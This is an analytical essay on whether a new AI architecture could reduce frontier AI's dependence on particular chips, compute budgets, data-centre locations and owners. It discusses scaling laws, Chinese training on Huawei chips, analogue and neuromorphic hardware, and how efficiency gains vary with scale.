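# Whether a new AI architecture could separate capability from particular hardware and owners

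## What AI capability depends on today, and what ending the dependence would mean

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of 2026 are large language models, which take in text, and often images or sound, and produce a continuation piece by piece. Companies train and run these models on very large numbers of specialised chips, and a few firms own most of the world's supply. This dependence may last, or it may be specific to current methods. A different design might reach the same ability with far less hardware, or with another kind, and then building and running advanced AI would no longer depend on owning the largest data centres.

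AI today depends on its hardware in several ways, and a discovery could remove one of them without changing the others. The chance that a new architecture could separate capability from particular hardware and owners therefore depends on which of them it would have to remove.

### How a language model works

Nearly all large language models share one architecture, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. An architecture is the design of a model, including which operations it performs and how information passes between them. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, more than a hundred in some large models.

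Each layer works in two steps. In the first, called attention, it computes three new vectors for every token, known as a query, a key and a value. It multiplies each token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, which gives a score for each pair. It turns each token's scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. This lets the vector for "it" take in information from the noun that "it" stands for, even if that noun is twenty words back. In the second step, a small neural network processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

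The numbers a model uses to compute the queries, keys, values and everything else are its parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training searches for good parameters by running the model on text, checking how much probability it gave to the token that came next, and adjusting every parameter slightly to raise that probability. The training program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on worked examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed, and anyone with a copy and a suitable machine can use the model, which is called inference.

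Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations on real numbers, such as additions or multiplications. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because the training program also works backwards through the model to calculate how to change each parameter. Training compute, the total FLOP used to produce a model, is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in use for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This matches the entry in the database of Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.

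By the same rule, training a model takes about as much computation as running the finished model on three times as many tokens as it was trained on, and a popular product can process more than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's computing in 2025 about evenly between research and training on one side and inference on the other.

### What a scaling law states

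Larger training runs give better models, and they do so with some regularity. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, for how a model's error falls as training compute grows. A common form is:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

C is the training compute in FLOP. L is the loss, which measures the model's error at predicting text. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. E is the irreducible loss, the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is not fully predictable. A sets the size of the removable error at a given compute, and α, the scaling exponent, sets how fast that error shrinks as compute grows.

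*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fitted curves of this kind to small language models. It put E at 1.9, subtracted this from the measured losses, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOP upwards. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 1.9 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 15 per cent, as a geometric average. On that fit, no amount of compute would raise this average any higher.

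To halve the removable error, a developer must multiply compute by 2^(1/α), so small differences in the exponent α matter a great deal. An exponent of 0.1, for example, would require about a thousand times as much compute, while 0.2 would require 32 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues found different exponents for transformers and for LSTMs, an older language architecture that processes tokens one after another. This is some evidence that architecture can change the exponent, though the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage also grew with compute, which is awkward for anyone hoping to do without large data centres.

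Loss is also not capability. People care whether a model can write a working program or find a flaw in a proof, and the link between those abilities and the model's error at predicting text is known only from observation. The link looks fairly good. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, across models whose compute differed about fiftyfold. So among models of one generation, capability does follow compute. But the method assumes this relationship, which a new architecture might break. It would overestimate the compute of a model that scored high with little training compute, and nobody would notice the error from the table of estimates alone. Epoch AI already declines to use the method for "reasoning" models,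 which use extra compute on each answer.

### The present scale

The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and still listed it as the largest known run in a summary from September 2026 or later. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at best. At 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 H100s would take nearly five months to complete the run.

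Epoch AI's lists give no training compute figure for the closed frontier models of 2026, the leading models whose developers keep the parameters private. Guesses on internet forums reach about 10^27 FLOP, but they rest on assumed chip counts and training times. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4 would give 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by the middle of 2026. This is only an extrapolation, and the trend has exceptions. In one prominent case, Epoch AI judged that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

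Published figures of this kind cover only the final training run. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that about $500 million of that went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A developer who already knew what worked could skip much of that spending.

Electricity is a second measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware for the AI developer Anthropic. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2, which belongs to xAI's successor SpaceXAI, is second at about 946 megawatts. About 80 per cent of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order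 of the top two is uncertain. Colossus 2 ranks first in computing capacity, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The two rankings can differ because some chips do more work per watt than others.

AI capability also depends on money. According to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan more than $720 billion in capital spending for 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Their October guidance was about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). These sums cover all capital projects, but most of the money goes to AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. Even so, chips are in short supply. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum,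 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief telling analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

### Why the question matters

A good deal of forecasting and policy assumes that this dependence will last. Epoch AI extends current trends to project around 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may need stricter oversight. The United States forbids the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese firms, although LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* notes that the rules do not block remote access to computing. An analysis of trade data in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* is consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having been smuggled into China through Malaysia, which suggests that buyers in China do not expect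 to manage without them. If a frontier model could be trained with a thousandth of the compute, the EU threshold would miss it and the export rules would be much less effective.

At least one confident prediction that the era of scale was ending has already failed. In the early 2020s CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, argued that growth in training compute could not go on for long because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large runs caused congestion between processors. It advised governments to put more weight on talent and better algorithms. Compute grew 600,000-fold between the two models it compared, from 2012 and 2020, which is a little over fivefold a year, and has grown at about that pace since. Because CSET expected scarcity to force the shift away from scale, its failed prediction is only weak evidence about whether a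 new architecture could bring that shift about.

### Five dependences

Here, "substrate" means the five things a capability depends on: the kind of hardware, the amount of computing needed for training, the amount needed for use, the hardware's location, and its owner. "Decoupling" means a large and lasting fall in how much a capability depends on one of these, and the term is useful only if we specify which one. Training and use are listed separately because the computing needed for one can fall without the other.

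A capability depends on a *kind of hardware* if running it on another kind would be impossible or much more expensive. Frontier models run on graphics processors, mostly Nvidia's, and on similar chips such as Google's TPUs, all built to multiply large tables of numbers. Ending this dependence would mean achieving frontier ability at comparable cost on a clearly different type of chip, such as the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers.

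Under the scaling law, capability depends on *training compute*, so a developer with much less compute gets a much weaker model. This dependence would end if a training run a hundred times smaller than the largest could produce a model as good as the best available at the time, and if that remained true after rivals had time to respond. Developers routinely match the best model of two years earlier for less money, but that is a much weaker achievement.

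*Inference compute* is the FLOP used each time someone runs a finished model. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. So older abilities are already becoming less dependent on inference compute, although part of the fall comes from cheaper chips rather than fewer operations. The best models at any given time remain dependent on it, and reasoning models get some of their ability by computing longer. Decoupling at the frontier would mean that the best available model could run at a useful speed on a machine such as a laptop.

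AI has become less dependent on a *single location* without any new architecture. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* cites Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples of models trained across several clusters of chips. But training at a few giant sites under one company's control still depends heavily on location. Complete decoupling would let many small sites train a frontier model together over ordinary internet connections, so that losing any one building or region made little difference. Inference is already closer to this, since copies of a finished model can run wherever there are enough chips.

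Dependence on an owner is more complicated, because one party may own the chips and another the model. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The Colossus 1 data centre belongs to SpaceXAI, and Epoch AI lists its competitor Anthropic as the user. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. That leaves a great deal of compute outside the leading laboratories, but ownership is concentrated. Five companies, the four big spenders and Oracle, held about 71 per cent of the total at that date, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A capability is free of its owners when no company, and no small group of companies acting together, could withhold it by refusing to sell, rent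 or license.

### Three cases that look like decoupling

Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and runs it on chips rented from Amazon. The developer can no longer raise the price, change the hospital's copy or switch it off. But the hospital still needs the same kind of chip and the same amount of computation for every token, and Amazon can still end the contract. The hospital also has no right to the next version, which will be available only if somebody pays for another training run and releases the result.

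Suppose a developer moves its model from Nvidia's chips to Google's. If the model works as well there, the developer no longer depends on one vendor, which can greatly strengthen its position in a negotiation. But the model performs the same multiplications as before, so it needs about the same amount of computing, and the developer still depends on the broad class of chips built for such multiplications.

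Dependence on compute is hardest to assess for a small model trained on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Distillation removes much of the dependence on inference compute, because the small model takes little compute to run. Training the small model may also take little compute, but somebody had to train the large model first. If the large model (the teacher) took 10^26 FLOP and the small one (the student) took 10^23, the total training compute is slightly more than 10^26. A single teacher can serve a thousand students, and it is fair to assign each a thousandth of the teacher's compute, but that share does not measure dependence. As long as every new level of ability needs a new large teacher, someone with a very large data centre has to train that teacher first.

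### An event to forecast

"AI will need less hardware" is too vague to carry a probability. The following statement is narrow enough to come out true or false:

> Before 1 January 2032, a model with a new architecture scores within three points of the best model of its day on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its training compute, including that of any teacher model, is at most one hundredth of the compute used in the largest training run with a public estimate at that date. A transformer trained on the same data with the same compute does not score within three points of the best model. A second organisation reproduces the result within a year.

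The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The frontier score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points is about eleven weeks of progress. The three-point margin allows for noise in the index but still excludes models well behind the frontier. The comparison with a transformer helps avoid crediting the architecture for gains that came from better data. A second organisation is required because a decoupling has to last.

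With Grok 4 as the reference, the limit today would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s could do that in about five months, which puts it within reach of a mid-sized company or a well-funded university. The reference is a public estimate because the true figures for closed models are secret. If the secret runs are larger, the test is stricter than it looks, which seems better than being too lenient. The horizon is the end of 2031, to leave time for a new method to appear after the largest sites now under construction are finished, which is due to happen in 2027 and 2028.

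The largest developers might adopt the new architecture first and apply all their compute to it. The frontier would then jump, and smaller groups using the same method might fall outside the three-point margin. In that case the event would not occur, even though the new method had changed the relation between compute and capability. That is the correct result for this question, because the best capability would still depend on the most compute.

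The event covers only training compute. The other four kinds of dependence each need a separate yes-or-no answer for the same model: whether it trains at similar cost on a clearly different type of chip, whether it runs on a laptop, whether many small sites could have trained it together, and whether its makers could have built it without permission from the five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute.

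## Whether AI is tied to a particular kind of hardware

Any general-purpose computer with enough memory and time can run any program, including a trained AI model. Computer scientists call this property universality, and because of it no frontier model strictly needs Nvidia's chips, or graphics chips of any kind. Some philosophers defend a broader claim, substrate independence, that a mind or an ability depends on the pattern of processing and not on the material that carries it out. That claim is controversial for consciousness, but a digital model can run on different hardware whether or not the claim is true.

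The dispute is about how long AI computations take on different hardware. At two bytes each, the parameters of Llama 3.1-405B fill about 810 gigabytes, far more than a good laptop's working memory, so the laptop would have to read them from disk for every token. At 5 gigabytes a second, this would take nearly three minutes per token, or 18 hours for a 400-token answer. Training the model at a trillion operations a second would take more than a million years.

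*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives an old example of an idea that had to wait for suitable hardware. In 1837 Charles Babbage designed an analytical engine that could, in theory, carry out any computation. He never built it, partly because he had trouble making precise enough parts. Engineers rediscovered his main ideas about a century later, when electronics made them workable.

### The hardware lottery

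In an essay written at Google, Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the deep neural network. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard method of training such networks, by the 1960s, and by 1989 they had combined it with a layered network for images. The field still took decades to accept the approach, and Hooker attributes much of the delay to the processors of the time. A general-purpose processor (CPU) handles complicated instructions well, but it works through them one after another and fetches its data through a narrow channel from memory. A neural network needs a vast number of simple multiplications at once. Graphics processors, which engineers developed for video games and film, do this well. In 2012 a Google team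 used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four graphics processors.

The transformer fits these chips even better. During training the whole text is known in advance, so the program can compute the queries, keys and values for every token in an 8,000-token passage together, by multiplying one large table of numbers by another. The chip reads each parameter from memory once and uses it 8,000 times. An H100 reads only about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers per second from its main memory, far fewer than it can process, so it must use each number about 300 times to keep its arithmetic units busy.

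A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, keeps a running summary of the text and updates it after each token. Each update depends on the one before it, so a passage of 8,000 tokens takes 8,000 small steps in a row. Developers can process hundreds of passages side by side, which lets the chip use each parameter more often, but extra chips do little to reduce the time each passage takes. A transformer can process the tokens of a passage in parallel, but mainly in training and in reading a prompt, since it also writes its answers one token at a time.

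The transformer's good fit with available chips does not fully explain its success. Gundlach and colleagues compared architectures by FLOP, a count that doesn't depend on how well a chip handles each operation, and their LSTMs still did worse. The evidence is weaker for other designs. Hooker cites capsule networks, a 2017 image-recognition model, which run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on graphics processors and TPUs. They might have become better on hardware that suited them, but Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different chips. The hardware lottery is therefore a good reason to think that better architectures could have gone unnoticed, but it can't be used to estimate how many there are or how good they might be.

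An unusual architecture might have to wait years for a chip that suits it. Using figures from 2019, Hooker estimates that a next-generation chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. A chip pays for itself only if it is used for more than three years, so manufacturers prefer operations they expect to remain in demand, above all matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this preference could lock research into transformers while alternatives, such as diffusion models that generate text by gradually refining a whole passage, go without efficient hardware.

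*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write algorithms for chips that do not yet exist, because working software gives manufacturers a reason to build the chips. The window for the event defined in the previous section closes at the end of 2031. If an architecture needed a new kind of chip, its developers would probably have to convince a manufacturer by about 2028 to leave time for design, production and a large training run. An architecture that suits existing chips does not face this deadline, so it is more likely to succeed.

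### Moving models between chip makers

AI depends much less on any one vendor than on matrix-multiplying chips in general. Google has trained its Gemini models on its own TPUs from the start, and Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. These companies disclose little about how much engineering this took. More detailed accounts come from China, where American export rules have forced developers to look for substitutes.

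In April 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, launched a preview of its V4 model, adapted for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei said that its chips did some of the training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. The Standard's *China's AI darling DeepSeek previews new model adapted for Huawei chip technology* (2026) reports that DeepSeek did not disclose which processors it had used. V4 is therefore good evidence that a strong model can run on Huawei's chips, but much weaker evidence that one can be trained on them. In June, Feng's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were doing well at inference but still struggling with training.

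Companies now report stronger examples of training without Nvidia chips. The delivery and services company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips and over 35 trillion tokens. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that the model beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on two programming benchmarks but trailed them on several others. Meituan did not name the chipmaker, and outsiders could not download the model to check the company's claims when the article was written. Alibaba also says it is training its next models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*.

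*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report from China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes the training of a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. The 910C is strong at matrix multiplication but weaker at other arithmetic and at reading from memory. Each layer of a model adds some of that other work, so the lab used 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones. This raised training speed by about 10 per cent at a similar number of parameters. According to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026), the lab also released the model in a format for PyTorch, the standard software on Nvidia's chips, so it can run on other hardware. The model came third of six in both programming and agent tasks in tests by the Chinese organisation SuperCLUE, which makes it respectable, though probably some way behind the frontier.

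How much performance is lost when a model moves to different chips depends heavily on how much work the engineers put in. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute continued training the largest DeepSeek-V4 model on Ascend 910C chips and measured what share of the chips' theoretical peak speed went into useful arithmetic. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that the share rose from 11.67 per cent with the publicly available recipe to 34.22 per cent after the team reorganised the communication between chips and rewrote the slowest routines. The same job then needed about a third of the chip time. The higher share is not far below the 40 per cent assumed earlier for H100s.

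The profile of the untuned run helps explain the low starting point. Communication between chips took 52 per cent of the measured device time. Sparse attention, a newer technique in which the model processes each token using only a selection of earlier ones, took about a quarter of the rest. Matrix multiplications kept their part of the chip more than 90 per cent busy, but sparse attention left the arithmetic units mostly idle while the chip looked up and moved scattered data. On this hardware, that idle time cancels much of the saving from doing fewer operations.

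Running a finished model is easier than training one, but it can still take a lot of work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes getting two versions of a smaller DeepSeek-V4 model to work on 16 Ascend devices, which took twelve changes to Huawei's version of the inference software. One error corrupted the model's output without causing a crash. The chips also failed intermittently under load, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Speed peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell beyond that. The image-reading version eventually matched or exceeded its reference scores. Yu concludes that engineering work, more than buying hardware, dominates the total cost.

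Yu's study covers one site and one software version, has no controlled comparison with Nvidia, and counts patches instead of weeks of work. However, *MindVL* (2025) had already reported the same general finding, that simple adaptation of Nvidia-based training software to Ascend was expensive and lost performance. Switching chips can be difficult even when the maker stays the same. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* suggests that adoption of Huawei's latest system may be slow because its redesigned chip requires major software changes, although short supply could also explain it.

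A buyer who leaves Nvidia may also end up just as dependent on someone else. Huawei's rotating chairman said the company cannot meet demand even within China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei's training chip for early 2027 should perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, while Nvidia's 2026 chip performs 17.5 × 10^15, nearly nine times as many. Huawei makes up for this by connecting more chips, which uses more electricity. Chinese firms have little choice, since in November 2026 the United States also moved to restrict their remote use of advanced chips abroad, previously a gap in the export rules.

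All these moves are within one broad class of hardware. *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, used a more unusual kind. It was trained on up to 64 systems from Cerebras, an American company that makes a single processor from an entire silicon wafer. A separate memory service stores the parameters and sends them to the processors, which avoids much of the work of splitting a model across many graphics chips. The layout is very different, but the hardware still does digital matrix arithmetic. None of these cases shows that a frontier model could be trained cheaply on ordinary CPUs.

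### Mortal computation

A developer can move a model between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's because both are digital. Every digital chip is designed to give the same result for the same calculation, apart from small rounding differences, so a file of parameters works on any of them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called this kind of computation immortal in 2022. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him as saying, "The knowledge does not die when the hardware dies."

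Digital circuits use energy to produce clean ones and zeros at every step. An analogue device can use the physics of its parts more directly, for example by adding electric currents on a wire. But no two analogue devices are exactly alike. If a device learns with its own irregularities, it can be cheap and imprecise, but the parameters it learns are useful only in that device. Hinton calls this mortal computation.

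*Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) explains that backpropagation needs an exact description of the forward calculation for its backward pass. Nobody has one for an irregular analogue device, so such a device needs a different way of learning. Hinton's alternative, the forward-forward algorithm, runs the network forwards twice, once on real data and once on false data. Each layer adjusts its own parameters so that it responds strongly to the real data and weakly to the false. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) adds that a chip using such a method would not have to convert analogue signals to digital ones for a backward pass. There is little evidence that the algorithm works at scale. The tests in *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* used handwritten digits and film reviews, which are tiny problems compared with training a language model.

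Mortal computation would also lose the main economic advantage of software. A company that wants 10,000 copies of a digital model trains it once and copies the file. With mortal devices, it would have to train 10,000 times, so each training run would have to cost a ten-thousandth as much to keep the total the same. Large training runs also rely on copying, because thousands of chips hold identical parameters, process different text and combine their adjustments. Hinton suggests distillation from an old device to a new one as a partial remedy, but every new device would still need its own training.

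Such a device might make AI far less dependent on large supplies of electricity, and after selling it, the developer could not revoke or alter what it had learned. But the capability would be tied to one physical object, so nobody could download it and an open-weight release would be impossible.

### Unconventional chips

Several kinds of experimental chip are designed to achieve some of these energy savings without necessarily giving up the ability to copy a model. In-memory chips do arithmetic where they store the parameters, which avoids moving data. In the analogue version, each memory cell acts as an adjustable resistor. The chip applies a voltage to each row of cells, the current through each cell is the voltage multiplied by the cell's conductance, and the currents add up along each column. The chip therefore performs a whole matrix multiplication in roughly one physical step. Neuromorphic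 chips imitate the brain's use of brief pulses, and their circuits do most of their work only when a pulse arrives. Thermodynamic chips use random electrical noise to draw samples from a probability distribution, which takes an ordinary chip many calculations.

Working hardware exists at small scale for analogue, neuromorphic and thermodynamic computing. In 2023, IBM researchers used analogue memory chips, with conventional electronics doing part of the work, to run a speech-recognition network with tens of millions of parameters, several thousand times fewer than Llama 3.1-405B. In 2025, researchers adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's neuromorphic Loihi 2 chip, and reported preliminary figures of up to three times the speed and half the energy use of a transformer on a small graphics processor. The start-up Normal Computing built a thermodynamic circuit with eight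 cells, enough to demonstrate the principle on small mathematical problems.

Extropic, another thermodynamic start-up, made a much larger claim in 2025 based on simulations. It estimated that its design could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a graphics processor. The estimate is for an easy benchmark and does not carry over to language models.

Simulations can overstate the performance of even well-understood digital chips. The summary of *TeleChat to Xing4* presents a 4.68-fold gain in the speed of reading long prompts as a measurement, but the body of the report says the figure comes from a simulation with Huawei's own software and warns that such results may be more optimistic than real deployment. Since this concern applies even to a chip already in production, a ten-thousandfold estimate for an unbuilt chip deserves very little weight.

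### Designing models and chips together

*AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year roadmap by Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), aims to make AI training and inference 1,000 times more efficient by fitting chips and models to each other more closely. The group includes researchers from Nvidia, Google, AMD, IBM and many universities. They argue that moving data now takes more energy than computing with it, so chip designers should stack memory and processors or combine them. Model developers, in turn, would reduce the precision and data movement their models need. The group says models now change within months but chips take years, so each side designs for versions the other has already replaced.

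A thousandfold gain in ten years means doubling efficiency every year. This is a target, and the group does not claim to have measured anything close to it. Reaching it would offset only a little over four years of growth in frontier training compute at the recent pace.

The roadmap suggests a reason to doubt that a new architecture would separate capability from particular hardware. If the largest savings come from designing the algorithm and chip for each other, and a closer fit makes the algorithm run worse on other hardware, then the cheapest AI will also be the most tied to its hardware. A new architecture that cut costs a hundredfold might do so only on one unusual chip.

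The evidence supports the first premise only in part. The change from CPUs to graphics processors brought an enormous gain, and nothing rules out another that large. Among chips of the same broad class, the gains from fitting the architecture to the chip look much smaller. China Telecom's redesign for Ascend improved training performance by about 10 per cent, while the Shenzhen team made the same model run nearly three times as fast on the same chips, mostly through better software. The second premise is true of mortal computation by definition, and apparently of capsule networks. It is doubtful for the China Telecom model, which the lab designed for Huawei's chips and then released for use on others. The argument is therefore a serious obstacle for radical designs, but a weak one for architectures that still consist mostly of matrix multiplication.

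Even if an architecture depends on a particular kind of hardware, that does not determine who owns the hardware. An architecture could be useful only on a cheap chip that dozens of companies make, and its users would then be free of Nvidia and of the large data-centre owners. Graphics processors once played this role as consumer goods for video games, when four of them replaced a cluster that few organisations could have afforded.

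Graphics processors were cheap until they became valuable for AI. A chip that suits a new architecture will attract the same demand, and the richest buyers can outbid everyone else. Widespread manufacturing would help only if many independent firms could expand production quickly, which is rare even for commodity parts. For instance, three companies make most of the world's working-memory chips.

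The reply is stronger for machines that people already own, since nobody has to outbid a large company for them. Suppose a new architecture ran efficiently on ordinary laptops, at about a trillion operations a second each. A million laptops would take about two months to reach the training limit in the event defined earlier, 5 × 10^24 FLOP, if they never had to wait for one another. Over home internet connections they would wait a lot, so the architecture would have to need far less communication during training as well as run efficiently on laptop chips.

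## How a conceptual break differs from an efficiency gain

People who expect a new architecture to free AI from the largest data centres often call it a paradigm shift, a phrase the historian of science Thomas Kuhn made famous in 1962. In his account, scientists in a field normally share a paradigm, which is a set of theories, methods and model solutions, and they work on the puzzles it leaves open. When too many results do not fit, some scientists try a different paradigm. If the field adopts it, it changes which questions scientists ask and what counts as a good answer.

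Kuhn was describing communities of scientists, so his concept is hard to apply to a question about hardware. AI researchers could replace every idea behind the transformer and still need just as many chips, or they could fix one ordinary mistake in a training recipe and need far fewer. Here, a conceptual break means a change of method that alters the relation between compute and capability by more than the existing trend would have. Applying this definition requires an estimate of the trend and a way to compare two methods.

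### Constant, growing and shrinking gains

The usual measure of an efficiency gain is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old one. Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function, f(C), because the gain may differ between small and large training runs. The new method needs C/f(C) FLOP to produce a model as good as the old method produces with C FLOP. If f(C) is 4 when C is 10^22 FLOP, the new method needs 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

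Scaling laws give f a definite form. Take only the excess error, the part of the loss above the irreducible E, and suppose that it is a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new one. The two methods match when

b·(C/f)^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

Dividing by b and raising both sides to the power −1/β gives C/f = (a/b)^(−1/β)·C^(α/β), and therefore

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β)·C^(1−α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. Even a small difference in error can then mean a large gain. For example, if both exponents are 0.075 and a is ten per cent larger than b, the new method needs about 3.6 times less compute.

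If the new method has the higher exponent, the gain grows with compute. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.075, f is proportional to C^(1/3), so it rises tenfold for every thousandfold rise in C. A gain of 10 at 10^21 FLOP becomes 1,000 at 10^27 FLOP. This growth favours the owners of the largest data centres.

If the values are reversed, with α = 0.075 and β = 0.05, f is proportional to C^(−1/2) and falls tenfold for every hundredfold rise in C. A 1,000-fold gain at 10^21 FLOP disappears by 10^27 FLOP. Beyond that, the old method is better, and the largest developers would go back to it.

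An efficiency gain weakens the return to scale, meaning the advantage a developer gets from having more compute, only if the gain shrinks as compute grows. Consider two developers who use the same method, one with a hundred times the compute of the other. The smaller one's excess error is higher by a factor of 100^α, which is 1.41 when the exponent α is 0.075 and 1.26 when it is 0.05. A gain that is the same at every scale doesn't change this ratio. Even if everyone needed a thousand times less compute, and small laboratories could build today's best models, the developer with the most compute would still have the best model once it had adopted the new method.

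Some efficiency gains shrink with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes research on filtering, in which developers discard low-quality text before training. Filtering helps when they train with little compute, but the benefit falls as compute grows, until it is best to keep all the text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Researchers seem to find such methods quite often, but the gains tend to disappear before training reaches frontier scale.

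A gain that shrinks with scale but is still large at the frontier would be obvious in small experiments. For the event defined at the start, with Grok 4 as the reference, f must be at least 100 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the gain shrank as fast as in the example, it would be 100,000 at 5 × 10^20 FLOP. The new method could then match a transformer trained with that much compute using only 5 × 10^15 FLOP, or about 12 seconds of work for one H100. Nobody could overlook a gain that large, so such a method is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed among the ideas that researchers have already tested. It could still be an idea that nobody has had. The gain could also shrink much more slowly than in the example, but then it would do little to weaken the return to scale.

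### Where past gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues measured which kind of gain past improvements produced. They started with ablations, which swap one component of a model for an older version and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, using an older placement of normalisation, the step that keeps numbers inside the network at a similar size, multiplied the compute needed by 1.87. An older way of encoding the order of tokens multiplied it by 1.44, and an older activation function, which shapes each artificial neuron's response, by 1.17. The choice of schedule for the size of training adjustments made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

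Together, these gains saved less compute than multiplying them would predict. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 gives a 3.55× reduction, but a transformer with all four needed only 1.33× less compute than one with none. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, the total reduction was 7.9×, compared with 21.7× from multiplying the separate gains. Estimates that multiply published improvements together are therefore probably too high.

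The group then trained both architectures at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The fitted exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the transformer without the later changes, and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the later changes hardly affected the slope. On these fits, halving the excess error takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a modern transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. The transformer's gain over the LSTM grew from 7.9× at an excess error of 3.4 to 29× at the lower, harder threshold of 2.5.

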